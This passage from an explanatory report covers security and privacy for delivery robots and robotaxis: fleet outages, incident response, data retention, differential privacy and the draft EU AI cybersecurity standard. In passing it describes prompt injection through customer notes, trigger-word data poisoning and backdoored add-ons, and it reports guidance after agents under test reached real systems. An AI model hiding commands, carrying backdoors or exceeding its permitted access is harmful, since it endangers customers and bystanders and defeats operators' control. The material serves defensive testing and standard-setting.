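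To see how such a backlog grows, suppose a company has 1,000 cars on the road and enough remote staff to answer 20 requests a minute. On a normal day each car requests help once every two hours, or about 8 requests a minute in total, so waits are short. In a power cut each car requests help once for every 20 minutes it drives, so the total jumps to 50 a minute. The queue grows until 600 cars are standing still, when the other 400 send only as many requests as the staff can answer. Each car that joins the queue at that point waits half an hour. An attacker who could make the cars request help more often, for example by interfering with their sensors, could cause a similar backlog without taking control of any of them.

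"If you have thousands of robotaxis that stop, you have a problem," Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous vehicle safety, said in Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage*. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wants the federal government to require backup remote operations for such emergencies, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025). Extra staff would shorten the queue, but they couldn't help a car with no connection, and the outage also disrupted mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

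It was also unclear who could order the fleet off the road. The mayor, Daniel Lurie, sent Waymo's chief executive five text messages in three hours about places where cars were blocking traffic, according to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages*. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves. Telling cars to pull over is much better than freezing them instantly, because each car looks for a place where it won't block the road.

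Waymo has since added a way to send instructions to the whole fleet. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reports that cars can now learn of a regional power cut and cross dark junctions without asking a remote worker. This should prevent the same backlog, but it also creates a valuable target, because anyone who could forge the instruction could change how every car behaves at junctions. A company can limit the danger by making each instruction expire within hours and apply only to a marked area. A car should follow the instruction only where its own cameras show that the lights are out, and it should still stop at the junction before crossing without confirmation. Orders to stop the fleet need similar limits, and could take effect one district at a time.

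### Evidence, new keys and the return to service

If the delivery company discovers at night that an intruder controls its fleet server, the supervisor on duty needs permission to disconnect it at once, even though this will halt every delivery. Eddy (2026), in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, reports that after intrusions across government and critical infrastructure, the US cyber defence agency, CISA, urged organisations in December to settle such permissions in advance. Saul (2026), who leads an incident response team at Amazon Web Services, recommends listing every key and account that an AI system uses and working out beforehand which parts a company can isolate without breaking its service.

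The order of the next steps matters:

1. The company disconnects the server from the robots, which finish any crossing and park.
2. Before restarting anything, investigators copy the server's memory, because a restart erases it. They also collect the logs, which may contain personal data.
3. Engineers find out how the intruder got in, close that route, and rebuild the server from a copy made before the intrusion.
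4. The company replaces every key that the intruder could have read.
5. A few robots return to work under close watch, then the rest.

Logs are useful as evidence only if the intruder couldn't change them. The robots and the server should therefore send each entry to a separate machine that accepts new entries but doesn't allow old ones to be deleted. If each entry also includes a fingerprint of the one before, investigators can detect a missing or altered entry in the middle of the record.

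If the company replaced the keys before rebuilding the server, the intruder could read the new ones. The robots also need a way to recognise a genuine new key. If a robot accepts any replacement approved with its old key, a thief who has the old key can install a replacement of their own. A separate recovery key that the company keeps offline solves this, like the offline keys in a signed-update system. Without one, a technician would have to visit all hundred robots and install the new keys by cable.

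Many organisations never finish this step. GitGuardian, which sells tools for finding leaked keys and passwords, found that 64% of the valid ones it discovered in 2022 still worked in January 2026, according to The Hacker News' *Credential Remediation Is Slow When You Don’t Know What Will Break* (2026). As the title suggests, owners often hesitate because they don't know which programs depend on an old key. They could look this up in the list that Saul recommends.

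The October 2026 NIST, NSA and CISA guidance on control incidents sets out ten voluntary practices, which may also suit companies that only use AI agents. The examples in the last column adapt them to the delivery company's planner.

| Stage | Practices | Example for the delivery company |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Technical controls; 2. Readiness of staff and organisation | The planner can reach only listed servers, and staff rehearse a shutdown |
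| Detect | 3. Monitoring for unexpected activity; 4. Testing and protecting the monitors | Testers stage a forbidden action to see whether the alarm works |
| Respond | 5. Collecting and analysing evidence; 6. Limiting and shutting down the activity | Staff save the planner's recent inputs and suspend it |
| Recover | 7. Checking and strengthening containment before a restart | Engineers confirm that the planner can't repeat the action |
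| Report | 8. Coordinating with those affected; 9. Notifying government; 10. Informing the public | The company contacts the owner of any system the planner entered |

After the summer's incidents, in which models under test reached real systems, the agencies advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit misconfigured systems. They recommend a written policy for responding to particular events, and software that carries out the response automatically. They also want companies to record near-misses, in which an agent almost caused an incident. Johnson adds that senior executives should hear the risks and then help decide whether to pause or restart a project. That suits a restart, which can wait for a meeting, but the night supervisor or the software must be able to start an emergency shutdown alone.

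The guidance also asks organisations to set up a channel through which outsiders can report an incident. Waymo had a hotline for emergency services on the night of the power cut, but it told San Francisco's supervisors that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed answers to the hotline. City officials said one response took almost an hour. A delivery company should give its emergency line its own staff, with the authority to move a robot, so that firefighters don't have to wait while staff handle requests from other robots.

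## Privacy in machines that watch their surroundings

The cameras and logs that help the delivery company investigate an intrusion also record people who have nothing to do with it. Keeping those records confidential doesn't settle the privacy question of whether the company should gather and use them at all. If the company encrypted all its video and then sold a list of the people who walk past a clinic on Tuesdays, it would invade their privacy even though nobody had broken in.

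### What a delivery robot records

Serve Robotics and Starship both run fleets of pavement delivery robots. The table compares Serve Robotics' *Privacy Notice* (2026) with Starship's *Privacy Policy* (2025). Both documents are the companies' own descriptions, not audit results.

| | Serve | Starship |
|---|---|---|
| Video | Cameras monitor the surroundings throughout a trip | Cameras record the trip, some at low resolution or only up to knee level |
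| Sound | Yes; in Australia, only when an event triggers the microphones | None |
| Remote staff | Supervise the robots; for Australia, support may come from Mexico, the Philippines or Colombia | See an obscured live feed when a robot needs help |
| Storage | No fixed period | Up to 30 days on the robot; 90 days on servers for most uploads |
| Other uses | Training AI, modelling how people move, sharing analytics with third parties | Mapping, software testing, safety improvements |
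| Police | In response to valid legal process | May share limited data to prevent or detect crime |

Customers give companies more personal data than passers-by do. Serve's own ordering app collects their names, phone numbers, saved addresses and delivery instructions and, with permission, their exact location while the app is open. Nuro's *Privacy Policy* states that sensors inside its vehicles' delivery compartments may capture images and sounds of the person collecting the goods. A robot waiting at a front door may also film the person who answers and part of the hall behind them. Drones can film gardens from above, although according to Manna's *Privacy commitment*, the drone company automatically blurs anyone in the picture and stores no footage.

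In early 2023 two men tried to steal a Serve robot in Los Angeles. According to 404 Media's *Food Delivery Robots Are Feeding Camera Footage to the LAPD*, a Serve employee emailed the robot's video to the police in March, months before the company answered a subpoena. Few people would object to a company reporting an attempted theft of its own property, but Chris Gilliard, a surveillance expert, asked whether Serve would refuse if the police wanted footage of a particular neighbourhood. Serve now says that it releases recordings only in response to valid legal process. This policy limits voluntary sharing, but a court can still order the company to hand over footage.

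### Cases with no outside hacker

In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused General Motors of collecting drivers' exact locations, sometimes every three seconds, and selling them without consent. The company also sold records of hard braking, speeding and late-night driving to consumer reporting agencies. Insurers used the agencies' reports to set prices or refuse cover. The FTC alleged that the sign-up process was so confusing that some drivers didn't know they had signed up.

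The FTC finalised its order on 14 January 2026, according to MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026). The order bans General Motors from giving such data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. According to the FTC, the company must also, for twenty years, obtain drivers' express consent before collecting data from their cars, with exceptions such as sending a location to emergency services, and let drivers obtain and delete their data. Stronger encryption would not have prevented the sales, because the company itself supplied the data to the buyers.

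*The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) describes tests in which Unitree's G1 humanoid reported its physical state and surroundings to servers in China every five minutes without telling its user. Modern encryption protected the reports from eavesdroppers, but the user had not chosen who received them. A related paper, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), calls this covert surveillance and notes that the microphones fed a continuous stream to other software inside the robot. However, the researchers could not confirm that any sound or video left the machine. Their evidence is good for the status reports but much weaker for spying on conversations, which matters when governments cite data flows to justify import bans.

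Employees can misuse recordings that a company has good reason to hold. Reuters reported in April 2023, based on interviews with former Tesla employees, that staff had shared customers' camera footage in internal chats between 2019 and 2022. The footage included crashes and a naked man approaching a car. Tesla had told customers that the recordings were anonymous, but some former employees said the software they used could show where a recording was made. These employees needed access to the footage to label images for training, so log-in checks would not have kept them out.

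### Recording less and deleting sooner

Data that a robot never collects can't be leaked or misused. A delivery company can point cameras downwards, leave out microphones and lower the camera resolution as long as the robot can still see kerbs. Starship's robots have twelve cameras, but according to Starship's *What can we help you with?*, remote assistants see only a lower-resolution feed, which the company obscures further to hide identities.

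Blurring faces on the robot protects people better than blurring them later on a server, because the clear images never leave the machine. idealworks, which makes a factory transport robot, uses the server method. Its *Data privacy statement iw hub* describes uploading images and then anonymising them. Any image that nobody has fetched for processing is automatically deleted after 30 days. Until the images are anonymised or deleted, an intruder or a curious employee could see the originals.

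Blurring software also misses some faces. If the delivery company's robots pass 50 faces on each of their 3,000 daily trips and the software finds 98% of them, it leaves 3,000 faces a day unblurred. Even a blurred person may be recognisable from a distinctive coat or from the front door they are opening. IAPP's *Privacy in the age of robotics*, guidance from an association of privacy professionals, warns that someone may be able to re-identify people even after the best anonymisation.

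Deleting video sooner limits how much anyone can take at once. If a hundred robots each record ten hours a day, the company holds 30,000 hours of video under a 30-day rule but only 3,000 under a three-day rule. Thirty days is a common limit, and Knightscope's *Privacy Policy* sets it for raw video on its security robots. The rule has to cover copies too, since a clip an engineer saves for training can outlast the original by years.

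### Pseudonyms that change on the road

Cars with vehicle-to-vehicle radios broadcast their position, speed and direction up to ten times a second so that other cars can avoid them. Each message needs a digital signature, or anyone could fake messages from a car that doesn't exist. But if a car always signed with the same key, somebody with a few roadside receivers could track it from home to work. The car therefore carries a batch of certificates that don't name it, called pseudonyms, and switches between them every few minutes. In the main American design, it gets 20 certificates for each week.

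Switching pseudonyms does little to protect privacy on an empty road. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves 2 metres between messages, so when one pseudonym disappears and another appears 2 metres further on, an observer can tell that both belong to the same car. Switching works better if several cars stop transmitting, mix at a junction and emerge with new pseudonyms. With five indistinguishable cars, the observer has a 1 in 5 chance of following the right one, and after three such junctions the chance is 1 in 125. However, other drivers need the messages most at junctions.

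Pseudonyms also help an attacker, because a hacked car with 20 valid certificates can appear to be 20 cars. To remove that car, someone must link all its certificates. The American design divides the linking information between two authorities, which can identify a misbehaving car's certificates together, but neither authority can track a car by itself.

### Counting passers-by with differential privacy

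Suppose a city asks the delivery company how many people pass a corner between 8 and 9 a.m. Someone who knew about every other passer-by could use an exact count to work out whether Anna was there. Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the answer.

Let D be a data set that includes Anna's record and D′ the same data set without it. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for any two data sets that differ by one person, in either order, and for every set S of possible results,

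Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

Including one person's data can make any published result at most e^ε times as likely, so a smaller ε gives stronger protection. When ε = 0.5, this limit is about 1.65. An observer who thought there was a 50% chance that Anna passed the corner could then be at most 62% sure after seeing the result.

If the robot counts each person at most once, Anna can change the total by only 1. The company then adds noise from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2, which has a sharp peak at zero. The chance that the noise exceeds *t* in either direction is e^(−t/2), so 95% of results fall within about 6 of the true count. If 412 people passed, the city will usually see a figure between 406 and 418, which is accurate enough to plan a crossing. If only three people passed at 3 a.m., the noise hides most of the information.

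Repeated counts weaken the protection because the values of ε add up for someone who passes every day. The table is based on an assumed 412 people a day for 30 days.

| What the company publishes | Noise scale | 95% of errors within | Total ε for a daily commuter |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day's count | 2 | 6 | 0.5 |
| 30 daily counts with the same noise | 2 | 6 on each day | 15 |
| 30 daily counts with more noise | 60 | 180 on each day | 0.5 |
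| One total for the month | 60 | 180 in 12,360 | 0.5 |

At ε = 15, e^ε is more than three million, so the guarantee provides almost no privacy. Publishing one monthly total keeps ε at 0.5 and gives an error of about 1.5%, or 6 people a day on average. The city should ask for daily figures only if it needs them.

The noise protects only what the company publishes. Its staff can still see the original video unless the robot does the counting itself and deletes the images. Differential privacy also doesn't hide facts about groups, so a burglar could still learn from the figures that a street is usually empty at 3 a.m.

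### What a trained model can reveal

Serve lists training AI among its uses of robot data, and a trained model can reveal some of its training data. In membership inference, an attacker who already has a record, such as Anna's photograph, tries to work out whether the model trained on it. Models tend to make smaller errors on examples they have seen, so a small error suggests that the photograph was used. If all the training images came from outside one clinic, correctly guessing that Anna's photograph was among them would reveal that she had been there.

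In model inversion, an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct what the model learned about a person. In 2015, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart reconstructed a recognisable face from a small face-recognition model, using only the person's name and access to the model. The model was trained on images of just 40 people, so the result is weak evidence about models that learn from millions of images.

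More recent measurements suggest that the risk is modest for a typical record and higher for a repeated one. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran strong membership attacks on language models with up to a billion weights. In realistic settings, the attacks scored below 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Carlini and colleagues (2023) tried to recover 350,000 of the most duplicated training images from the image generator Stable Diffusion and obtained about a hundred near-copies. Neither study tested a robot's driving model. But someone who lives on a delivery route may appear in hundreds of frames, so the result for duplicated images is more relevant to them than the result for typical records.

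Developers can train a model with differential privacy by limiting how much each example changes the weights and adding noise to every update. This limits membership inference, which is working out whether someone's data was used in training. With ε = 0.5, a test that wrongly flags 1% of people outside the training data can correctly flag at most 1.65% of those inside. Google's VaultGemma, a language model from 2025 with a billion weights, has an ε of at most 2 for each training passage. Google detected no memorised text in it, but the model performed about as well as ordinary models from five years earlier. The guarantee covers each passage separately, so a company that wanted to protect the resident on the route would have to treat all their frames as one example, which would require knowing which frames show the same person.

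### Logs that catch intruders and record people

The delivery company needs logs to trace an intruder, but robot logs contain a lot of data about people. Boston Dynamics states in its *Stretch Privacy Notice*, which covers a warehouse robot, that service logs contain raw sensor data and may include camera images. Deleting the logs after three days would protect the people in those images but would also destroy the evidence of any intrusion that took a month to discover.

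The conflict becomes smaller when the company considers each kind of record separately. It might choose periods like these:

| Record | Use after an intrusion | What it reveals about people | Kept for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands and the key that signed each one | Tracing forged commands or stolen accounts | Staff working hours | One year |
| Text given to the planner | Finding hidden instructions | Customers' notes | 30 days |
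| Exact positions | Detecting false satellite signals | Where and when customers received orders | 30 days, then street name only |
| Video | Seeing what happened around a robot | Faces, companions and homes | Three days, unless there is an incident |

The company can justify keeping the command log longest because it is the most useful record for tracing an intruder and among the least revealing about the public. Video is harder to justify keeping because it helps less with tracing and reveals more about the public. The robot can also encrypt stored video with a public key, while two people at the company each hold half of the matching private key. A thief who opened the robot couldn't read the video, and no employee could browse it alone. However, engineers couldn't use the encrypted video for training, and investigators working at night would need both key holders to be available.

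The people who read the logs also need oversight. A record of which employee opened which video would have helped expose the video sharing at Tesla, although it would create more data about employees.

### Necessity and proportionality in European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) treats privacy and security as separate duties. Article 32 requires security appropriate to the risk, including encryption and regular testing where suitable. Article 25 requires companies to build data protection into a product's design and, by default, to process only the personal data that each purpose needs. This limit covers how much data they collect, how long they keep it and who can see it. A company could encrypt its robot's recordings well enough to satisfy Article 32 and still breach Article 25 because the robot records conversations it doesn't need.

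Companies also need a lawful basis for recording anyone. Starship relies on "legitimate interests" when its robots happen to film passers-by. To use this basis, a company must have a lawful aim, the recording must be necessary for it, and the interests of the people recorded must not outweigh it. The recording is necessary only if no less intrusive method would do the job reasonably well. Even then, it is proportionate only if the benefit justifies the remaining intrusion.

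Video used to avoid pedestrians passes both tests fairly easily if the robot deletes it soon afterwards. Sound is harder to justify, since Starship delivers groceries without recording any. Serve could answer that its microphones in Australia record for safety, and only when particular events trigger them, but a European regulator would still want to know which accidents the sound helps to prevent or explain. Selling a model of how pedestrians move is unrelated to delivering groceries, so it would need its own justification.

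Recital 49 of the GDPR gives some support for keeping security logs. It recognises network security as a legitimate interest, but only for processing that is "strictly necessary and proportionate". Keeping command logs for a year could meet that standard, but keeping street video for as long in case an intrusion comes to light probably would not.

These rules may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that would have narrowed the definition of personal data. On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU announced the member states' position in *Digital rulebook* (2026). According to White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*, the states want to keep the existing definition but make it easier to train AI on personal data, with safeguards for sensitive data. Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*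 (2026) criticises the position for making data easier to use, often at the expense of privacy.

Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament agrees its own position. *Ranking*, by the privacy campaign group noyb, analyses more than 1,000 amendments that MEPs proposed. On 17 November *Digitaler Omnibus*, a topic page of the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the changes as plans, so in December 2026 the delivery company has to follow the GDPR as it stands. A separate package amending the AI Act has moved faster. It lets developers process personal data where strictly necessary to find and correct bias, according to SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

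### Bystanders who cannot consent

Unlike customers, who can read a privacy notice before ordering, passers-by have no chance to read one before they encounter a delivery robot. Serve's robots in Australia carry visible notices with a QR code that links to the company's privacy terms, but by the time someone is close enough to scan the code, the robot has already filmed them. The notice therefore doesn't obtain their consent to being filmed, though it is still useful because it makes complaints possible.

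Bystanders also have trouble using their privacy rights after being recorded. Serve states that the US state privacy rights it describes don't apply to information collected in public spaces. Where the GDPR applies, Anna could ask for footage of herself, but a company that doesn't use face recognition can't search for her. Building a face database to answer such requests would make the privacy problem worse. Instead, she could give the time and place so the company could check which robot was there. It could then blur everyone else before sending her the clip.

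Illinois law requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of someone's face or hand geometry. Oberoi reports in *Lawsuits accuse Chicago delivery robot companies* that two customers in Chicago sued the delivery companies Serve and Coco under that law on 9 October 2026. The customers allege that the robots' cameras and laser scanners measured their faces and hands as they collected their food, and that the robots also scan people on the pavement. Coco denies collecting biometric data in Chicago. Serve says that its systems don't identify people or create biometric profiles.

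Serve's reply may not settle the case, because a machine can measure a face without knowing whose it is. If the court decides that an ordinary laser scan counts as face geometry, companies would need written consent from every stranger their robots scanned. That is impossible, so robot makers would have to avoid taking such measurements. If the court decides that only scans capable of identifying someone count, the law will offer passers-by little protection from ordinary street recording.

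A city can set privacy conditions for robots on behalf of people who can't negotiate with the operators themselves. Residents of Pleasanton, California, have petitioned for limits on robots that survey the city's streets, after one resident found almost no privacy rules for the fleet (Trujano, 2026, *Group of Pleasanton residents seek stronger data privacy restrictions*). A city could require delivery companies, as a condition of their permits, to record no sound, delete video within days and publish the number of police requests they receive. Residents would still have to share the pavement with the robots, but those who disliked the terms could vote for different officials.

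## How a legal duty becomes a testable security requirement

An inspector can check a permit condition such as "record no sound" by looking for a microphone, but most security duties are harder to check. Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be resilient against attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance. The technical solutions must be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks". Where appropriate, they must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. Resilience cannot be measured directly, so these requirements have to be turned into specific tasks and tests. In the EU, the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are mainly responsible for doing this.

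The duty may not bind the maker of a delivery robot directly. The law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that amendments in force since July 2026 moved machinery to a part of the Act where fewer of its duties apply. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, AI in machinery now has to meet only the sector's own safety rules, which must protect people equally well. Other software in the same company could still be high-risk, such as a program that assigns staff shifts based on their past behaviour. The company can also choose to follow the AI Act's cybersecurity standard, and a supermarket that hires its robots might insist on it.

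### The Commission's request

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, including cybersecurity. It replaced a 2023 request on which work had fallen far behind. The cybersecurity standard has to cover every element of Article 15(5). Where applicable, it must include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria", so that two assessors can reach the same answer about a product.

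Each standard also needs an annex that matches its clauses to legal requirements and lists any relevant requirements they don't cover. In the draft cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, this is Annex ZA, which determines how much legal protection a company gets. If the annex matches a clause to the words "data poisoning" in Article 15(5), a company that follows the clause can rely on it to meet the data poisoning requirement. If no clause deals with passwords on the fleet server, the company needs other evidence that those passwords are secure.

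CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's deadline of 31 August 2025. In October 2025 they adopted measures that their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional, including a small drafting group to finish the six most delayed drafts. prEN 18282 went out for public comment in May 2026.

### Inside the draft cybersecurity standard

A company that follows the CEN/CENELEC draft identifies its circumstances, vulnerabilities, threats and risks before it chooses defences. The draft defines circumstances as short-term conditions that shape a risk, and the environment as the long-term setting. For the delivery robot, the pavement and the fleet server belong to the environment. A street festival is a circumstance, as is a night when one supervisor watches a hundred robots. The company also lists its AI assets, such as the planner's weights,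 its training data and its standing instructions.

One vulnerability is that the planner can treat a customer's note as a command. The matching threat is a thief who hides a command in a note. The draft calls for links between vulnerabilities, threats and measures, so an assessor can look for vulnerabilities with no linked measure. The company then decides which risks are relevant and which it will accept, perhaps using a scoring method like the carmakers'. The results go into the company's general risk management, because the draft doesn't create a separate system for security.

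The draft arranges measures under the five verbs in Article 15(5). Against data poisoning, the delivery company might do the following:

1. Prevent: accept training examples only from named contractors, and record who changed each one.
2. Detect: add random words to test commands and look for unexpected plans.
3. Respond: withdraw a suspect model and return the robots to the previous version.
4. Resolve: remove the planted examples and train the model again.
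5. Control: keep the separate lock controller, so that a poisoned planner can't open the lid by itself.

The drafters use "control" to mean measures that limit the consequences of an attack over time. The lock controller works even if the company never discovers the poisoning.

The draft then lists kinds of test. The attacks and pass marks in this table are illustrations for the delivery robot.

| Problem | Example | Kind of test in the draft | Possible pass mark |
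|---|---|---|---|
| Data poisoning | A contractor's examples teach the planner to open the lid at a trigger word | Poisoning resistance | No unexpected request to open the lid in 2,995 commands with random words added |
| Model poisoning | A bought-in add-on contains a backdoor | Poisoning resistance | The same result with every add-on installed |
| Adversarial examples | A sticker makes the robot misread a crossing signal | Adversarial | The robot waits at all of 299 altered red signals |
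| Confidentiality attacks | Someone works out whose photographs trained the model | Confidentiality | The attack scores below 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing |
| Model flaws | An odd but harmless order makes the planner repeat one step forever | Model or algorithm exploitation | The robot stops safely within ten seconds every time |

Article 15(5) doesn't name prompt injection. The drafters define its direct and indirect forms and cover threats to generative models in a separate section, but that section is only about a page long and isn't organized under the five verbs. The sections on data poisoning and adversarial attacks are longer and more detailed. A company whose robot reads notes written by strangers will probably need other guidance on prompt injection, its most pressing AI problem.

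The draft also covers which events in a system's lifecycle should trigger new tests, what testers should assume an attacker knows, and red-team exercises that combine several attacks. The company has to document each stage, from the circumstances to the test results, and give users instructions. For the robot, the company might tell the operator to install updates within a week and never connect the planner to a second source of orders. An assessor can check whether the instructions exist and whether the testers assumed that operators would follow them.

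### Choosing a pass mark

Suppose the delivery company decides that its planner may follow a hostile sign no more than once in 1,000 readings. If the true failure rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests in a row find no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the company needs enough clean tests to make that chance 5% or less:

n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

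| Highest acceptable failure rate | Tests needed with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |

If the planner fails once, the company needs about 4,700 tests in total, with no second failure, to support the 1-in-1,000 limit. These figures apply only to hostile signs like the ones in the test. An attacker who adapts a sign to the planner can succeed much more often, so the result means little unless the company also records how many attempts the testers had, whether they could learn from failures, and whether they had a copy of the model. Another laboratory needs the same details and the exact model version to repeat the test. It should expect a similar failure rate but not identical answers, because a language model can respond differently to the same text.

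If a standard lets each provider choose its own limit, an assessor can confirm that the company met its limit of 1 in 1,000 but has no basis for saying that the limit was strict enough. A competitor could choose 1 in 100, run a tenth of the tests and also pass. The right limit depends partly on the consequences of a failure. Even 1 in 100 might be acceptable for signs that only send the robot on a detour, but a planner that could open the lid unaided would need a far lower rate.

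### Conventional security and the Cyber Resilience Act

prEN 18282 leaves out conventional cybersecurity, which covers the weaknesses that AI shares with other software. Most of the robot and car takeovers that researchers have demonstrated used such weaknesses, including the Unitree G1's open Bluetooth set-up and the Subaru website that reset employees' passwords. A robot could therefore pass every test in the draft and still obey a stranger with a phone. The drafters intend companies to use the standard alongside others. However, Article 15(5) isn't limited to weaknesses that only AI has, and the Commission asked for a standard that covers all of it. Either Annex ZA will have to show the gap, or another standard will have to fill it.

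The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, fills much of the gap. It applies to most hardware and software that can connect to another device or a network. Makers must sell products with secure default settings and no known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must use controls such as authentication to keep out unauthorised users, protect data and commands against tampering, limit the attack surface, and be able to supply security updates. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* explains that the rules extend, where relevant, to cloud services that support a product's functions, so a robot maker would have to secure both the robot and the server it supplies with it.

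Under Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act, a high-risk AI system that meets that Act's requirements also counts as meeting the cybersecurity duty in Article 15 of the AI Act. The maker has to show in its declaration of conformity that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires, so it still has to address poisoning and adversarial examples. The system must also meet Article 15's separate requirements on accuracy and robustness.

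Some of the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements are easy to check. iTeh Standards' *Cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements* describes a draft standard on handling vulnerabilities, under which a maker draws up a software bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. The list must include at least the components the product uses directly. An assessor can compare it with the software on a robot. When a component turns out to have a flaw, the maker can search the list to see which robots contain that component. A list with only the required minimum would miss a flawed component inside another component.

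Companies that want one baseline for both kinds of weakness can use ETSI EN 304 223, from the European telecommunications standards body. Help Net Security's *A new European standard outlines security requirements for AI* describes it as combining established security practices with measures for AI-specific risks, including indirect prompt injection. The Commission sent its AI Act request only to CEN and CENELEC, but told them to take ETSI's work into account.

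prEN 18282 is also flexible about its own measures. If a technique is not "reasonably attainable", the provider can use another one and justify the choice in its technical documentation. The drafters' reason is that AI security methods are still developing and don't suit every system. A small robot might lack the computing power to check each plan with a second model, for example, and rely on the lock controller instead. But a company could also use this principle to avoid a measure that is merely expensive. An assessor can guard against that by asking the alternative to pass the same test as the measure it replaces.

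### Citation and presumption of conformity

After the public comment period, the drafters revise the text and CEN/CENELEC members vote on it. The European Commission then reviews the finished standard. It listed some of its criteria in its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The text should leave no room for arbitrary choices, and the tests should be reproducible. Requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the maker's competence or resources. The Commission tried out these criteria on all the draft AI standards in February 2025 and found several problems, including with the level of detail in the technical requirements.

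Once the Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal, products that meet it benefit from the presumption of conformity. In its reply, the Commission describes their makers as "automatically deemed compliant". *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, explains that the presumption is rebuttable. Authorities can still ask questions, but the burden of proof shifts in the company's favour. Suppose a researcher shows that a planner reveals customers' addresses. If its maker followed a cited standard that covers such leaks, the authority would have to show that the product still breaks the law, whereas a maker that used its own method would have to prove that the method was good enough.

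The Commission can later restrict or withdraw a standard's citation if the European Parliament or a member state objects that the standard doesn't fully meet the legal requirements.

EN 18286, on quality management, was the first AI Act standard to complete this route. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the standard in July. It gained legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). Because the standard supports Article 17 of the Act, following it creates no presumption of conformity with the Act's cybersecurity requirements.

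| Law or standard | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI Act duties for stand-alone high-risk systems | Apply from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026 |
| AI Act duties for high-risk AI in products under listed EU safety laws | Apply from 2 August 2028 |
| EN 18286, quality management for AI | Cited in the Official Journal |
| prEN 18282, cybersecurity for AI | Public comment closed in mid-July; not yet cited |
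| Cyber Resilience Act | Most duties apply from 11 December 2027, under the Act as adopted |
| EN 40000-1-1 and EN 40000-1-2, vocabulary and general principles for the Cyber Resilience Act | Published in November 2026 |
| Other Cyber Resilience Act standards | More than 30 in preparation |

Lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties partly because the standards were late. The delay has a lasting effect. Orrick notes that a stand-alone system on the market before 2 December 2027 has to meet the duties only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems that public authorities use are an exception and must comply by August 2030. The Commission's request to CEN and CENELEC expires on 28 February 2027, so a much longer delay to prEN 18282 would probably require an extension or a new request.

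### Process, outcome and prescription

A security requirement can specify a process a company must follow, an outcome it must achieve or a particular action it must take. An assessor would check something different in each case.

| Style | Requirement for the delivery robot | What an assessor could check | What the check could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process | Keep a threat analysis and review it after major changes | Dated records, including whether the team rescored the command server when AI made attacks faster | An attack the team never thought of |
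| Outcome | Resist forged commands to open the lid | Whether testers can open it in two weeks with agreed equipment and knowledge | An attack that takes three weeks, or one that somebody invents later |
| Prescription | Never give two robots the same password | The passwords on several robots, and how the factory generates them | A way in that needs no password |

A process can deal with attacks that nobody knew about when the rule was written, but it is useful only if the company aims it at the right harm. The Commission considered using ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI in an organisation, for Article 17 of the AI Act. It rejected the standard because its concept of risk and its overall objective differ from the Act's. ISO's risk vocabulary defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on an organisation's objectives. The Act defines it as the probability and severity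 of harm, and aims to protect health, safety and fundamental rights. Under ISO's definition, a company could run an excellent process to protect its profits while paying little attention to the cyclist its robot might hit.

prEN 18282 contains a trace of the same problem. The introduction refers to harm to safety, health and fundamental rights, but a note to the definition of cybersecurity risk, which the drafters based on an ISO standard, refers to harm "to an organization". The final version should correct this, because a company that read only the definition could leave bystanders out of its assessment.

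Outcome requirements come closest to what the public wants from a robot. They also let the maker choose the method, so a new defence can replace an old one without changing the rule. But they are hard to test. As the pass-mark calculation shows, an assessor may need thousands of trials to support even a modest claim about a planner, and can never try every attack.

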